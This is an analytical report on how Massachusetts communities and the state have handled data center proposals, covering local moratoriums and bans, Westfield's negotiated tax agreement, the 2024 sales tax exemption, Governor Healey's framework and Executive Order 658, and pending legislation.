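Lowell's ordinance was easy to copy. "We can replace 'the city of Lowell' with 'the Town of Wilmington,'" Mark Gauthier told his town's Economic Development Committee, according to Wilmington Apple's *Wilmington Economic Development Committee Endorses Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026). In June the committee voted 6–0, with two abstentions, to recommend putting a moratorium to the town's voters. By the end of April, two small western towns, Gill and Heath, had prepared moratoriums that also covered battery storage.

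Greenfield's moratorium is more elaborate. The City of Greenfield's *Data Center Moratorium* (2026) halts data centers for 365 days and allows one extension of up to 180 days. This text dates from September, and the council may have altered it before adopting it. It counts a building as a data center if servers and their supporting equipment fill more than a quarter of its floor area, or if housing them is its main purpose. It also covers networks of small computing units spread across people's homes. A data center cannot qualify as a warehouse or an office, which closes the same loophole that Holyoke closed.

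Under the Greenfield text, if the planning department has proposed nothing after 365 days, the council may extend the moratorium, but it must then propose zoning changes of its own. This does not guarantee that the council will pass any.

Northampton acted without a data center proposal. Cammalleri (2026) reported in *As Coca-Cola plant closes, Northampton weighs rules for AI data centers* that residents feared in August that a data center might replace the local Coca-Cola plant, which was about to close. Councilor Laurie Loisel hoped that a moratorium would "take the heat off" and let the council look at the question "with some measure of dispassion."

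Her argument differs a little from Mello's, since Mello wanted time for research and Loisel also wanted time for people to calm down.

The Reminder's *Northampton City Council considers data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the September proposal called for a 365-day moratorium, a possible 180-day extension, and a ten-member study committee that would report by April 1, 2027. Councilor Meg Robbins wanted to exempt computer rooms that only support another lawful business, which Holyoke's ordinance leaves open to interpretation. The council created the committee in October and passed the moratorium unanimously on November 5, after debating whether to include limits on electricity use, according to Cammalleri's *Northampton City Council unanimously approves yearlong moratorium on AI data centers* (2026). The moratorium took effect immediately, according to WHMP. If the committee reports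 by April 1, the council will have about seven months to turn its findings into zoning before the yearlong moratorium ends.

Agawam, which borders Westfield, chose a shorter pause of 270 days. Easthampton was still considering a moratorium in late August and had one by early November.

New Bedford, on the south coast, has an approach closer to Holyoke's. In late October, the city advanced a ban with no end date, meant to give planners time to research a way to approve data centers later, according to *New Bedford advances measure to ban data centers* (Ferguson, 2026).

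Mansfield capped data centers' power demand without first imposing a pause. Its zoning allows only data centers with a maximum projected demand of 2 MW or less, a tenth of what Chestnut River wanted in Holyoke. They also need a special permit and can go only in three districts, according to *Mansfield Pulls Plug On Mega Data Centers* (2026) on Hoodline, an AI-assisted news page. Hoodline dates the town meeting vote to May 5, but Holyoke's Meg Magrath-Smith told WAMC that Mansfield had its ordinance in late April.

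| Community | Measure | Date and vote | Main terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowell | Moratorium | March 10, 2026; 10–0, one abstention | 360 days, up to 180 more; covers expansions | *Massachusetts Moratoria* |
| Mansfield | Cap | Late April or May 5, 2026; town meeting | 2 MW, by special permit, in three districts | Hoodline |
| Westfield | Moratorium | July 6, 2026; unanimous | 365 days; extension only on public health grounds | The Reminder |
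| Agawam | Moratorium | By early September 2026 | 270 days | The Reminder |
| Greenfield | Moratorium | By early November 2026 | 365 days, up to 180 more, in the September text | City of Greenfield |
| Easthampton | Moratorium | By early November 2026 | Temporary halt | Cammalleri |
| Northampton | Moratorium | November 5, 2026; unanimous | One year | Cammalleri |
| New Bedford | Ban | Advanced in late October 2026 | No end date | Ferguson |

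### From a pause to lasting rules

Shutesbury, a hill town of fewer than 2,000 people, has probably come closest to turning a pause into permanent rules. Someone asked the town's land use clerk about data centers in the summer of 2025, and the Planning Board voted 6–1 to propose a moratorium, the Greenfield Recorder reported. Town meeting adopted it on September 30, 2025. That was more than five months before Lowell's moratorium, which BINJ called the first in Massachusetts but which was at most the first in a city.

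The board wanted time to write "reasonable regulation" for the town meeting in spring 2026, according to Shutesbury Planning Board (2025). By mid-February it already had a detailed draft with comments from the town's lawyer. The draft permits "micro" data centers of up to 150 square feet, about the size of a bedroom, and a "small" class above that (Shutesbury Planning Board, 2026). Another version of the draft requires data centers to follow state and local noise rules and to have plantings that hide them from the road.

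What became of the draft is less clear. The moratorium was due to end on June 30, 2026, yet in November Cammalleri listed Shutesbury among the communities with a ban. Voters may have adopted rules so strict that reporters call them a ban, or the original prohibition may have outlasted the moratorium. The 2025 measure listed data centers as prohibited in each of the town's four zoning districts, and that entry does not seem to have its own end date.

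Greenfield's text has the same feature, with a "no" in all eleven districts. Read literally, it would keep data centers illegal after the 365-day moratorium unless the council voted to change the table. A court might well decide that the entries expire with the moratorium, since the stated purpose is temporary.

A community can also write rules without pausing first. Mansfield and Southborough, a town west of Boston, have both adopted data center zoning. *Massachusetts Moratoria* listed every moratorium its compilers had found by April 2026, and neither town was on the list. The attorney general's office approved Southborough's rules but cautioned that parts of them might be challenged in court as too restrictive, according to My Southborough's *AG's approval of recent Town zoning changes came with cautions*. A pause protects a community from new applications while it writes its rules, which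 matters more in a city that developers are already considering.

None of the cities with moratoriums is known to have finished its permanent rules, and on December 4 Klein said towns and the Legislature were still scrambling to draft them. Most have had only a few months to write them. Mansfield's cap and Shutesbury's draft would both exclude nearly any commercial data center, so their effect would be close to that of Holyoke's ban. But these are only two towns, and Shutesbury had no developer proposing a project.

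Lowell will be a better test because its large operator, Markley, has the support of a unionized workforce but faces neighbors who want it contained. The city council has until about March 5 to adopt new zoning or extend the pause by a two-thirds vote. If it does neither, Markley will presumably be free to seek further expansion under the old rules.

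## The case for building: jobs, taxes and a vacant mill

Chestnut River wanted to put its data center in the vacant former Hampden Papers complex at 100 Water Street. The Shoestring reported that the complex belongs to Green Thumb Industries, which planned to grow marijuana there but never did. Sublime Systems, which makes low-carbon cement, had planned a plant on the same street but put it on hold after losing a large federal grant. Mayor Joshua Garcia told BusinessWest's *Community Spotlight* that "it certainly doesn't look like this is going to happen." The realistic alternative to the data center may have been an empty mill, at least for some years.

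Servistar made a similar argument in Westfield. Its application to the state (Servistar Realties, 2021) described wet, awkwardly divided land where developers had already given up on a gas power plant and a FedEx distribution center. Donald Humason, then mayor, called the campus a "unicorn," according to the real estate publisher IREI. "No warehouses, no trucks," he said, and he looked forward to jobs and tax revenue.

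### Chestnut River's proposal

The company called its 20 MW project a "micro facility," and WAMC put the cost at about $200 million. Co-managing director Benjamin Marshall said it would use little or no city water because its closed-loop cooling system would recirculate the same water, and that Holyoke's supply would be sufficient for a facility ten times the size. Under a dedicated agreement with Holyoke Gas & Electric, the company would cover the whole cost of serving the facility, and nothing would be added to residents' bills. Marshall said a nearby substation had room for the load.

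Garcia compared the project with the university computing center in size and power use, but said a commercial company would pay property tax, potentially $2 million a year, or about $53 for each resident of Holyoke. The estimate does not look inflated, since it is only 1 percent of the project's reported cost and Holyoke taxes commercial property at well above that rate. Garcia may have expected the assessors to value the building far below what the company spent on it, or the company to get a tax break.

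WAMC and NEPM both interviewed Marshall, but neither reported how many people the data center would employ or how it would control noise. Marshall told WAMC that the project was still in the planning phase and that the company could adjust it.

### Marshall's argument and the residents' reply

After the vote, Marshall told NEPM that "a lot of fear was about the giant hyperscale campuses elsewhere." He described his own project as a small reuse of a vacant mill, running on local hydropower and "designed to pay its own way." Before the vote, he had told WAMC that a two-year pause would be unfortunate, but that he would rather the council take its time than rush.

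He was right about the difference in scale. A gigawatt campus draws fifty times as much power as the 20 MW Chestnut River wanted, and many of the worst stories about data centers come from campuses of that kind. But some of the residents' objections applied at the smaller scale too. The project would have given the Flats one more industrial neighbor, and 20 MW is a lot of power for Holyoke. The hydropower claim was also weaker than it sounded, because the city's utility has no surplus hydroelectric output to sell.

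Rosa Goncalves, a Holyoke native studying at the Rochester Institute of Technology, criticized the cooling system. She told WAMC that the operator of a closed loop still has to replace the water at some point, and that the system needs more electricity because the water must be cooled before it recirculates. Saving water this way usually does take more electricity, so Marshall's answer on water made the question about power somewhat harder.

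The company's timing also hurt it. Its contact with Holyoke Gas & Electric in December 2025 was normal, since a project can't go ahead without power and developers usually approach the utility early. But if Marshall had presented the mill project at the council's hearing on the ban, he would have had more time to explain how it differed from a giant campus. Instead, many residents learned of it in May, after the hearing had closed, and had reason to wonder what else they had not heard.

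After the ban, Marshall told The Shoestring that communities deserved "the real numbers on power, water, jobs, and tax revenue." He told NEPM that Chestnut River would look at other former manufacturing cities with vacant buildings and suitable zoning rather than fight the ban. He said these cities usually needed help with their tax base, which is also roughly why Garcia liked the project.

### Construction work

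Members of Local 7 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) attended Westfield's June 18 meeting and told The Shoestring that a data center would bring construction jobs, other work and tax revenue. Jeremy Dunn, the local's business manager, called it "an injection into the local economy" that would only benefit residents.

Data centers are unusually good projects for electricians because so much of the building is power equipment. The work can also go on for years. Servistar's Erik Bartone told a 2021 hearing that "the construction never ends," according to The Westfield News' *Data Center 'finished negotiating' size of payment*. There is some support for this in Lowell, where Markley has proposed expansions throughout the past decade, its chief information officer, Charlie Desourdy, told CommonWealth Beacon. IBEW members wore "Stand with Markley" shirts to the moratorium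 hearing.

In its application, Servistar promised about 1,800 construction jobs for each of ten buildings, or 18,000 in all. The draft payment agreement in Servistar's *Westfield Data Center Campus* (2021) listed about 1,800 for the whole project. The two figures are compatible if the same workers moved from one building to the next. Servistar planned to put up roughly one building at a time, so 1,800 is the better guide to how many people would be at work on a given day. Connecticut Public (2025) later reported a similar number, up to 2,000 construction jobs for close to a decade.

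That would still be a great deal of work for the region, but Westfield could not know how much of it would go to city residents. In a 2021 newspaper commentary, *City can get a better deal on data center*, Councilor Dave Flaherty wrote that Servistar would not guarantee anything for local contractors and had said only that it would try.

### Permanent jobs

Data centers employ far fewer people once they are finished than while they are being built. A very large one usually employs dozens to a few hundred people, after thousands during construction, according to Skinner's *How many jobs do data centers create?* (2026). The jobs tend to pay well, at more than twice the national average wage according to *The Community and Economic Impacts of Data Centers* (2026), a report by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

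Servistar promised more than 400 permanent jobs, or about 40 per building, with average pay of over $100,000 a year. The number of jobs seems plausible, because Markley's Lowell site employs about 100 people, roughly twice as many for its floor area as Servistar expected. If all 400 jobs appeared, the payroll would be at least $40 million a year, several times what the campus would pay the city. But according to Flaherty, the company would not put any number of jobs or any wage in the contract.

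The application also claimed 1,200 indirect jobs, three for every permanent one. The Westmass Area Development Corporation's *Westfield Lands $2.7 Billion Data Campus* gives the same figure. Bartone expected suppliers and other businesses to settle near the campus. The application listed engineers, architects and lawyers among the indirect jobs but did not explain how the total was calculated, so this is the least reliable of its numbers.

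For Holyoke, the closest comparisons are two old paper mills in Maine. Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that Nautilus Data Technologies planned a $300 million, 60 MW data center with up to 30 jobs at a mill in Millinocket. NEPM (2026) reported that a developer promised more than 100 jobs from a $550 million project at the Androscoggin Mill in Jay. If Chestnut River had needed as many people per megawatt as Nautilus, it would have hired ten. But even a small data center needs staff day and night, so the actual number might have been a few dozen.

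Developers have found it hard to build data centers at vacant mills near hydroelectric dams, despite the idea's appeal. Neither Maine project has been built. Nautilus could not get the AI customer it wanted because the site could not supply enough power, and the Jay project was on hold in June.

Servistar's own application cited plans for a city industrial park half a mile away with 1,100 permanent jobs on 74 acres, about six times as many jobs per acre as the data center campus. But the park would pay only $1.3 million a year in property tax, and the campus would pay roughly twice as much per acre, even after adjusting for inflation. The park is therefore the better option for jobs, if tenants can be found for it, and the better argument for a data center is tax revenue.

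### Servistar's payment agreement

Massachusetts law allows a city to replace property tax with negotiated payments when a developer builds on land that qualifies as blighted. Servistar negotiated a 40-year agreement of this kind with Humason. The Westfield Planning Board (2021) endorsed the project 6–1, citing the payments, the jobs and new revenue for Westfield Gas & Electric, but said the city should also use the agreement to secure specific amenities. The City Council gave conditional approval that October. Three councilors voted no, including Flaherty and Kristen Mello, who later wrote the moratorium.

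Under the draft agreement, the city values the data center buildings at $60 per square foot and applies the 2021 commercial tax rate of $36.55 per $1,000 of value. Payments on each building are based on 20 percent of its value in its first year, rising to 100 percent in the fifth. The value then grows by 1 percent a year and the tax rate by 1.15 percent. The payments also cover all computers and other equipment at no extra charge.

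| Year after the first building opens | Data center buildings open | Projected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.5 million |
| 5 | 5 | $2.2 million |
| 10 | 9 | $5.7 million |
| 15 | 10, all paying in full | $8.6 million |
| 40 | 10 | $14.6 million |
| 40-year total | | $352 million |

About $91 million of the total is a state excise. The Westfield News reported that the city would receive this money too, so the table includes it.

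The total is probably somewhat too high. The payment schedule has the tenth building opening in year 11, but under the application's construction schedule it would not be finished until about year 14. Each building that opens late would bring in payments for fewer of the 40 years.

Delay also costs the city money, because the $60 value and the $36.55 rate apply in the first year after the campus opens, whenever that is. Servistar planned to open its first building at the end of 2024. Westfield Gas & Electric now expects the grid study and substation to take about five years, so 2031 is a more likely date. The payments would still start from the same 2021 figures, so in any given year the city would receive about an eighth less per square foot than if the campus had opened on schedule.

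### The size of the discount

How much Westfield gave up depends on how the assessors would otherwise have valued the campus. The following estimates leave out the computers, use the 2021 tax rate, and assume that all ten buildings are open and payments are made in full. On the same basis, the agreement would bring in about $6.4 million a year.

| Assumed value | Tax at the standard rate, per year | Discount under the agreement |
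|---|---|---|
| $340 per square foot, the average in Loudoun County, Virginia | $34 million | 82% |
| $450 per square foot, the low end in Billerica, Massachusetts | $45 million | 87% |
| $700 per square foot, the high end in Billerica | $70 million | 91% |
| $2.7 billion, the 2021 construction estimate | $99 million | 94% |
| $4 billion, an assumed cost today | $146 million | 96% |

The Loudoun and Billerica values come from Flaherty and cover only the buildings. The $4 billion is a round figure that allows for higher construction costs since 2021. Servistar's payment would not rise with the cost, because the formula is based on floor area.

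The $146 million figure overstates what Westfield lost. Assessors often value a commercial building at less than it cost, and state law limits a city's total property tax to 2.5 percent of the value of all its taxable property. By Flaherty's figures, the rest of Westfield's taxable property was worth about $3.7 billion and brought in $82 million a year. With a $4 billion campus added, the city could collect at most about $110 million more. If the city did not increase its spending and taxed every owner at the same rate, the campus would pay about $43 million and everyone else's bills would fall by about half.

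The Billerica values are the best guide, since those data centers are in the same state and, according to Flaherty, pay full rates. At $450 per square foot, with the same phase-in and annual increases, the campus would pay about $2.5 billion over the 40 years. The discount would then be about $2.1 billion, close to Flaherty's estimate of more than $2 billion.

This does not count the computers, which Flaherty valued at between $12 billion and $18 billion. They lose value quickly, so a city would be unwise to budget on taxing them at that price. But in Loudoun County, which he said collected $586.8 million a year from data centers, about 70 percent of the money came from business equipment. Westfield exempted that kind of equipment from tax, though it may be the most valuable part of a data center for a local government.

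### Whether Westfield could have got more

Bartone answered that the standard rate was irrelevant. He told the council and the Planning Board in 2021 that they could have "100 percent of something, or zero percent of nothing." On that view, the right comparison is with the tax the land already generates, about $122,000 a year at its 2021 value. Even the first year's payment would be four times that.

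His argument holds if the project would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Bartone said that energy made up 50 to 70 percent of a data center's expenses and that power cost more in Westfield than in Loudoun County, so the taxes had to be low. Flaherty thought Bartone was bluffing. He argued that data center companies needed a site in the Northeast, that Westfield had the best one, and that profit margins of around 50 percent left them plenty of room to pay. If Servistar left, he expected other developers to be interested.

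Events since then have favored Bartone on this point, as the site was evidently less valuable than Flaherty believed. One of Bartone's partners, John Fonfara, said in 2025 that the project had been dead for two years for lack of financing, despite the tax agreement. Another developer, Adam Winstanley, looked at a different Westfield site in 2024 and gave up. He told The Shoestring that a data center "does not work in Westfield or anywhere in New England" because of the price of electricity and the limits of the grid. Although demand for AI has grown enormously since 2021, no company has built on the site of Bartone's project.

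But even if Flaherty was wrong about the price, he had a point about the terms. The agreement sets no deadline for breaking ground, whereas Boston reserves the right to withdraw approval under the same law if construction does not start within a year. A deadline would have been a small burden on a serious developer. Westfield could also have started the annual increases in 2021, or asked for a share of the gains if the campus turned out to be worth far more than $60 per square foot.

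The agreement is not in effect because the project lacks some of the approvals it needs, and the Planning Board's refusal in October to extend the permit makes any payment less likely. Westfield's moratorium did not cost the city this revenue, since it did not affect Servistar's permit. Holyoke's ban did end a specific proposal, Chestnut River, which was smaller than Servistar's campus but probably a better deal for a city. By the mayor's estimate, Chestnut River would have paid about $100,000 a year per megawatt, compared with about $16,000 from Servistar's campus at full size.

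### Evidence from other places

Lowell has more experience with data center tax breaks than either city. If Markley's $77 million tax break covers the same 20 years as the $12 million it expects to pay in net taxes, Lowell is collecting roughly 13 percent of the full tax bill, a share similar to Westfield's under the Billerica comparison. Lowell also has the permanent jobs and a formerly blighted property that Councilor Rita Mercier called "magnificent." Whether these benefits are worth $77 million depends on what else would have moved into the property, a former spaghetti factory.

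Some places gain much more from data centers. *The daunting economic decision on data centers* (Brown, 2026) reports that they can bring localities substantial tax revenue, and Loudoun County is the obvious example. Mayor Ted Neitzke of Port Washington, Wisconsin, expects a data center to lower taxes, according to *The case for data centers* (Pfeiffer, Larson and Yu, 2026). But Loudoun has a large cluster of data centers and taxes their equipment, and one mill in Holyoke would not have reproduced that.

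State governments can lose money on the same projects that bring revenue to host cities. GBH's *Tax change lifts plans for hyperscale data center campus in Westfield* (2025) cited research by Good Jobs First, which tracks business subsidies, showing that at least ten states were losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue from data centers. When a state waives sales tax on servers, as Massachusetts decided to do in 2024, the state bears most of the cost, while the host city still collects whatever property tax it has negotiated.

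The Healey-Driscoll Administration's June statement of expectations listed construction jobs, local property tax revenue and infrastructure first among the benefits of data centers. Those benefits have the best evidence behind them. In August, people who wrote to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council were still asking how well the jobs would pay and who would be harmed if a project failed.

Holyoke's councilors had no firm answers to such questions in June. They had a promise of a power agreement, but not a signed one, and a tax estimate from the mayor. The company was partly at fault, though some of this uncertainty was normal for a project at such an early stage. A pause would have given Chestnut River time to produce a contract, a staffing plan and perhaps a named customer. It might also have shown that no customer could be found, as in Millinocket.

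## The state's position: data centers under conditions

In 2024 Massachusetts created a 20-year tax break to attract data centers. In September 2026 Governor Maura Healey told developers that the state would withhold permits from any large data center whose host community had not agreed to it. She has not proposed a ban or statewide moratorium, and her administration still expects data centers to bring jobs and tax revenue if developers cover the costs.

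Fifteen states were considering moratoriums at the time, according to The New Bedford Light's *Data centers subjected to local approvals under Healey order*. When a reporter asked why Massachusetts was not doing the same, Healey said what mattered was "that we actually have rules." Unlike Westfield's council, she is letting developers apply for permits while state agencies are still writing many of the rules.

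### The 2024 tax exemption

The Legislature put the exemption into an economic development law that Healey signed in November 2024. Massachusetts charges a 6.25 percent sales tax on most goods and a matching use tax on goods that a buyer brings in from elsewhere. A certified data center pays neither tax for 20 years on its equipment, software, electricity or construction costs. The owner can start the 20 years when it applies or up to five years later.

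The state's program page, *Massachusetts Qualified Data Center Sales and Use Tax Exemption*, lists the conditions for the exemption. An applicant must build or substantially refurbish at least 100,000 square feet of data center space on one parcel or adjoining parcels. It must also create or keep at least 100 jobs in Massachusetts within five years and invest at least $50 million within ten years. Each September it must report its jobs, its investment and how much it spent tax-free.

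The investment requirement is low for this industry. Chestnut River's project in Holyoke would have cost about four times the minimum. But it would probably have failed the jobs requirement, since a data center of that size might employ a few dozen people. Servistar planned ten buildings and promised more than 400 jobs, and would easily have met every condition if it had built what it planned. The exemption therefore favors the kind of campus that alarms residents over the reuse of a single mill.

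The sales tax exemption could save Servistar $750 million on the computers for its campus, which would cost $12 billion by Councilor Dave Flaherty's lower estimate. That is more than twice what Servistar projected it would pay Westfield over 40 years, and the company would save again each time it replaced its servers.

Nobody had applied for the sales tax exemption by late June, according to GBH's *Healey slams brakes on data center tax incentives* (2026). The program had opened only in May, under its final regulations, so this is weak evidence that developers did not want it. But GBH also attributed the state's small share of the data center boom to high energy costs, environmental rules and a shortage of open land, and the exemption does little about any of them. It takes 6.25 percent off the electric bill, far less than the gap between Massachusetts power prices and the national average.

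### The pause and the framework

On June 25, nine days after Holyoke's vote, Healey stopped accepting applications for the exemption until the state had "strong protections in place" against higher energy bills. Nobody had applied, so no company lost a tax break.

Holyoke's ban probably did not cause the state's policy change. Healey had already said in February that data centers needed to supply their own power, pay for it and avoid harming residents, Boston 25 News reported. In *Governor Healey Halts Data Center Tax Incentive and Calls for Strict Guardrails* (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2026), Energy and Environmental Affairs Secretary Rebecca Tepper described the policy as the product of months of talks with community groups, energy experts and labor organizations.

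Healey has since tried to distance herself from the exemption, which was in a bill she signed. "The sales tax exemption was not my idea," she said in September, and she told reporters to ask the Legislature why it was included.

Along with the pause, her administration published its framework, the *Statement of Expectations for Responsible Data Center Development and Operations in Massachusetts*. Its central idea is "bring your own clean energy." A developer should build or pay for enough clean generation to meet all of the facility's demand, either on site or somewhere that can deliver power to the New England grid. The developer should also cover the full cost of any grid upgrades, so that other customers do not pay for lines and substations they would not otherwise need. If the data center opens before its clean power is ready, the developer should compensate ratepayers in the meantime.

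The framework says developers should show that the local water supply can support their projects without harming existing users, and should pay for any extra infrastructure they need. It recommends closed-loop cooling, which Chestnut River had proposed, and reusing wastewater where feasible. It also says existing users should have priority during a drought.

The air and noise provisions are looser. Developers should use alternatives to diesel backup generators "where technically feasible." They should also check MassEnviroScreen, a state mapping tool, and avoid adding to the burden in places where it shows that pollution and poor health already overlap. Holyoke Councilor Israel Rivera had made much the same argument about the Flats.

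The labor section applies mainly to projects that receive public incentives. It recommends local hiring, apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which are union contracts that set pay and working conditions before construction starts.

Developers should also disclose a data center's size, likely expansion, annual and peak energy demand, water use, fuel use, hazardous substances and expected jobs. They should say whether they have requested more than one grid connection, because a developer may file requests at several sites and build at only one, which makes future demand look higher than it is. The framework also advises state agencies and municipalities against signing non-disclosure agreements.

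Only the pause had an immediate legal effect, since a company cannot claim the exemption without the state's certification. The rest was a list of things developers "should" do, mostly with examples of how. Green Energy Consumers Alliance's *What is Massachusetts Doing About Data Centers?*, published on September 7, noted that the framework was not legally binding. The administration acknowledged that some of its goals would need new legislation.

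The framework was supposed to have the most influence on companies seeking the exemption, but no company could seek it during the pause. Other developers still had to follow existing law, including local zoning, state limits on water withdrawals, and state review of on-site power plants larger than 25 MW.

Unions and environmental groups praised the framework. Michael Monahan of the electrical workers' union said the question was not whether the state needed data centers "but where they're built, how they're built, and who builds them." Cynthia Mendes, who directs Clean Water Action in the state, hoped for a "specific, transparent, and enforceable approach." The framework was fairly specific, but the state had no general way to enforce it until September.

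### Executive Order 658

Healey signed Executive Order 658 on September 8, effective that day. It made much of the framework, previously advisory, a condition for state permits. The order applies to new data centers with a peak demand of more than 25 MW and to expansions that add more than 25 MW, according to *Governor Healey Issues Executive Order Establishing New Requirements for Data Centers*, a summary by the law firm Pierce Atwood.

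Section 1 bars state permitting agencies, including the Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP), the Energy Facilities Siting Board and the office that runs state environmental reviews, from issuing a permit for a covered project until the applicant shows that the project conforms to the framework and submits a community benefits agreement. The state's Office of Environmental Justice and Equity alone decides whether the agreement meets state standards. Before filing the agreement, the applicant must also consult that office to confirm that the applicant has carried out "meaningful engagement," the Massachusetts Municipal Association reported.

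Section 5 requires a covered data center to obtain enough new clean generation to match the electricity it uses in a year. A 25 MW facility that ran at full power all year would need about 219,000 megawatt-hours. Because the generation must be new, a developer could not satisfy the rule by buying the output of an old hydroelectric dam, as Chestnut River hoped to do in Holyoke.

The test is annual, so it does not require clean power at every hour. A data center could count surplus solar power from sunny afternoons toward electricity it used on winter evenings, when gas plants might be supplying much of the grid. This makes the rule easier to meet, but a data center could comply and still add to demand for gas power.

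A data center that falls short must pay into a new Ratepayer Protection Fund, which the state will use to reduce electricity supply costs for all ratepayers. Healey said she wanted data centers to supply their own clean energy "on day one," and that those that could not would have to pay until they could, according to GBH's *Data centers will be subjected to local approvals under Healey order* (2026). MassDEP has until December 31, 2026, to set up the payment system. If the payment rate is low, developers may find it cheaper to keep paying than to build a clean energy supply.

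The order also bars state agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements with data centers. The ban does not cover cities, which have only the framework's advice, so it does not replace the local ban that Andy Montanaro asked Westfield's council to adopt in July.

The other main sections mostly assign work to state agencies.

| Section | What the order directs |
|---|---|
| 2 | Permitting agencies amend their regulations to fit the framework, as far as existing law allows |
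| 6 | State environmental officials evaluate greenhouse gas emissions from covered projects |
| 7 | MassDEP writes procedures to protect water quality and supply |
| 8 | The state issues guidance on annual reporting by operating data centers |
| 9 | The state publishes a guide for municipalities by December 31, 2026 |
| 10 | Agencies help municipalities that are evaluating a proposal |
| 11 | Agencies encourage union agreements, local hiring and apprenticeships |
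| 12 | The governor receives an annual report, starting in September 2027 |
| 14 | Nothing in the order requires an action that conflicts with state or federal law |

The municipal guide could help Westfield and Lowell, which have to write permanent rules before their moratoriums expire. The labor section is weaker than the unions might have hoped, because it only requires agencies to "encourage" good practices.

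*Massachusetts Establishes New Framework for Data Center Development* (2026), by the law firm Mintz, lists exemptions for certain facilities tied to accredited colleges, medical institutions, academic research and state-sponsored programs. Holyoke's university computing center would probably qualify, but it is too small for the order to affect it. Holyoke's council and the governor both treat academic computing more leniently than commercial data centers.

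### The order's legal authority

Massachusetts' *Executive Order No. 658* cites the article of the state constitution that establishes the office of governor, but no statute that specifically authorizes the new permit conditions. A governor can generally tell agencies how to use the powers they have, but cannot give them powers the Legislature has not granted. Section 14 reflects this limit, as does the instruction in Section 2 to stay within existing authority.

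Under the order, MassDEP must refuse an air permit to a 30 MW data center that has no community benefits agreement, even if it meets every requirement in the state's air pollution rules. The developer could argue in court that the air pollution law does not require such an agreement for a permit. MassDEP could try to add the requirement to its regulations, but it would still need a statute broad enough to support that requirement.

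Pierce Atwood raised this general problem, noting that an executive order cannot amend state or municipal law or bypass the legislative and regulatory process. The firm's land-use clients might benefit from a narrow reading, but the point is standard. The water and emissions requirements are probably the safest because they are close to what MassDEP already regulates.

The payment requirement is harder to judge. MassDEP already runs the Clean Energy Standard, which requires electricity sellers to get a rising share of their power from clean sources or pay for the shortfall. That gives the agency a model and some relevant authority. But the order would put the obligation on large customers rather than sellers, and a developer might argue that only the Legislature can do that. No court appears to have ruled on any part of the order.

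A later governor could also revoke it without asking the Legislature. Repealing Holyoke's ban, by comparison, would take nine votes on the City Council.

### The bills in the Legislature

Legislation would solve most of these problems, and both chambers have passed energy bills with data center provisions. The House passed its bill first, 128–27, on February 26 (Massachusetts Legislature, *An Act relative to energy affordability, clean power and economic competitiveness*, 2026). Two Lowell representatives, Rodney Elliott and Tara Hong, were responsible for the data center language. It would require data centers of 20 MW or more to get at least 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources, InsideLowell reported. A data center seeking a permit for fossil-fuel backup generators would first have to show that on-site batteries were not feasible.

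The House bill would also create a separate tariff, which sets the rates and terms for selling electricity to data centers. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Consolidated Amendment "C" to H5151* would have each electric company design the tariff so that other customers do not pay for cost increases caused by data centers. The tariff is also meant to encourage data centers to use less energy and capture their waste heat. These rules may or may not apply to city-owned utilities like those in Holyoke and Westfield.

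The Senate passed its bill 32–8 around the beginning of July. The bill includes Amendment 162, by Senator Vanna Howard of Lowell, which made most of the framework's headings conditions of the tax exemption. Section 3 of *Senate No. 3166* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026) would require applicants to meet state requirements on energy, water, public health, labor, community benefits and disclosure, among other things. The economic development office could refuse, suspend or revoke the exemption if applicants did not comply.

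A data center that did not want the exemption could ignore Section 3. The section also does not change local zoning, so it would neither weaken Holyoke's ban nor help another city adopt one.

Howard's amendment was much weaker than some press accounts suggested. The Greenfield Recorder reported that it would require new data centers to use their own clean energy, phase out fossil-fuel backup and pay for any gas infrastructure they needed. Section 3 contains none of those specific requirements. The Senate considered a redraft, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Data Center Tax Credits*, so the newspaper may have been describing an earlier text.

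Howard proposed such rules three weeks later, as an amendment to a separate economic development bill. Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3213* (2026) is by far the strictest of the state proposals. It would require data centers of 20 MW or more to run entirely on new clean energy. Those with fossil-fuel backup generators would have to replace a quarter of that capacity by 2030, half by 2035 and all of it by 2040. Developers would have to analyze how a project would add to existing pollution in the area, sign a project labor agreement and publish environmental readings in real time.

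The utilities' contracts with data centers would have to include protections, such as minimum charges, collateral and exit fees, in case a utility builds a substation for a data center that then closes or never uses the power it ordered. Neither the state nor a city could issue or renew permits for a data center that failed to comply, even if the data center wasn't seeking a tax break.

It is unclear whether the Senate adopted this amendment, but it had not become law by early December. On December 3, Garcia (2026) wrote in *Massachusetts Needs to Stop Debating and Address the Energy Affordability Crisis Now* that the state had "zero protections" to keep ratepayers from paying for data centers. That criticism was harsh given the governor's order, but the order's payment system was not due until the end of the month. Another amendment to the economic development bill proposed a council to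 study data centers, with a seat for a resident of a host community (Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment S3178-1*). It is also unclear what happened to that amendment.

### Senator Velis

John Velis, whose state Senate district includes Westfield and Holyoke, co-sponsored the 2024 tax break. By the summer of 2026, he told the Greenfield Recorder, he was hearing about data centers almost everywhere he went in his district. He said communities ended up "on the hook" for higher water and energy costs, and called this "fundamentally unfair."

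He filed his own amendment to the state Senate's energy bill, titled *Data Center Cost Responsibility*. It would have applied to data centers of 20 MW or more and barred electric distribution companies from passing the costs of serving them on to residential and commercial customers. A data center would have had to post a bond or other security in case it closed early or used less power than promised, and to obtain a written statement from the local water supplier that there was enough water.

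The Senate rejected Velis's amendment. He then supported Howard's, which he described as codifying the governor's framework, and said he was pleased that it included many of his ideas. His own version was stronger on electricity costs because it would have applied to every large data center that signed a contract with a distribution company. Howard's covers only those that want the exemption and leaves the details to regulators.

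Velis still expects developers to build data centers, but he seems to have moved from offering them a tax break to insisting that they pay their own costs. His amendment included a clause that its rules should support "continued data center development in the Commonwealth." He said in *Velis Files Amendment on Data Center Cost Responsibility* that he would keep pursuing the issue whatever happened to the amendment.

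### The two cities' projects under the state rules

Holyoke's ban on data centers stopped Chestnut River's 20 MW project, which was too small to fall under the governor's order. If the city had not passed the ban, the company could have sought its state permits without a community benefits agreement, new clean generation or payments to the fund.

The administration may have taken the 25 MW threshold from the existing rule for state review of on-site power plants. A size threshold for power plants has little to do with how much demand a host city can absorb. In Holyoke, a data center could draw a third of the city's peak demand without being subject to the order.

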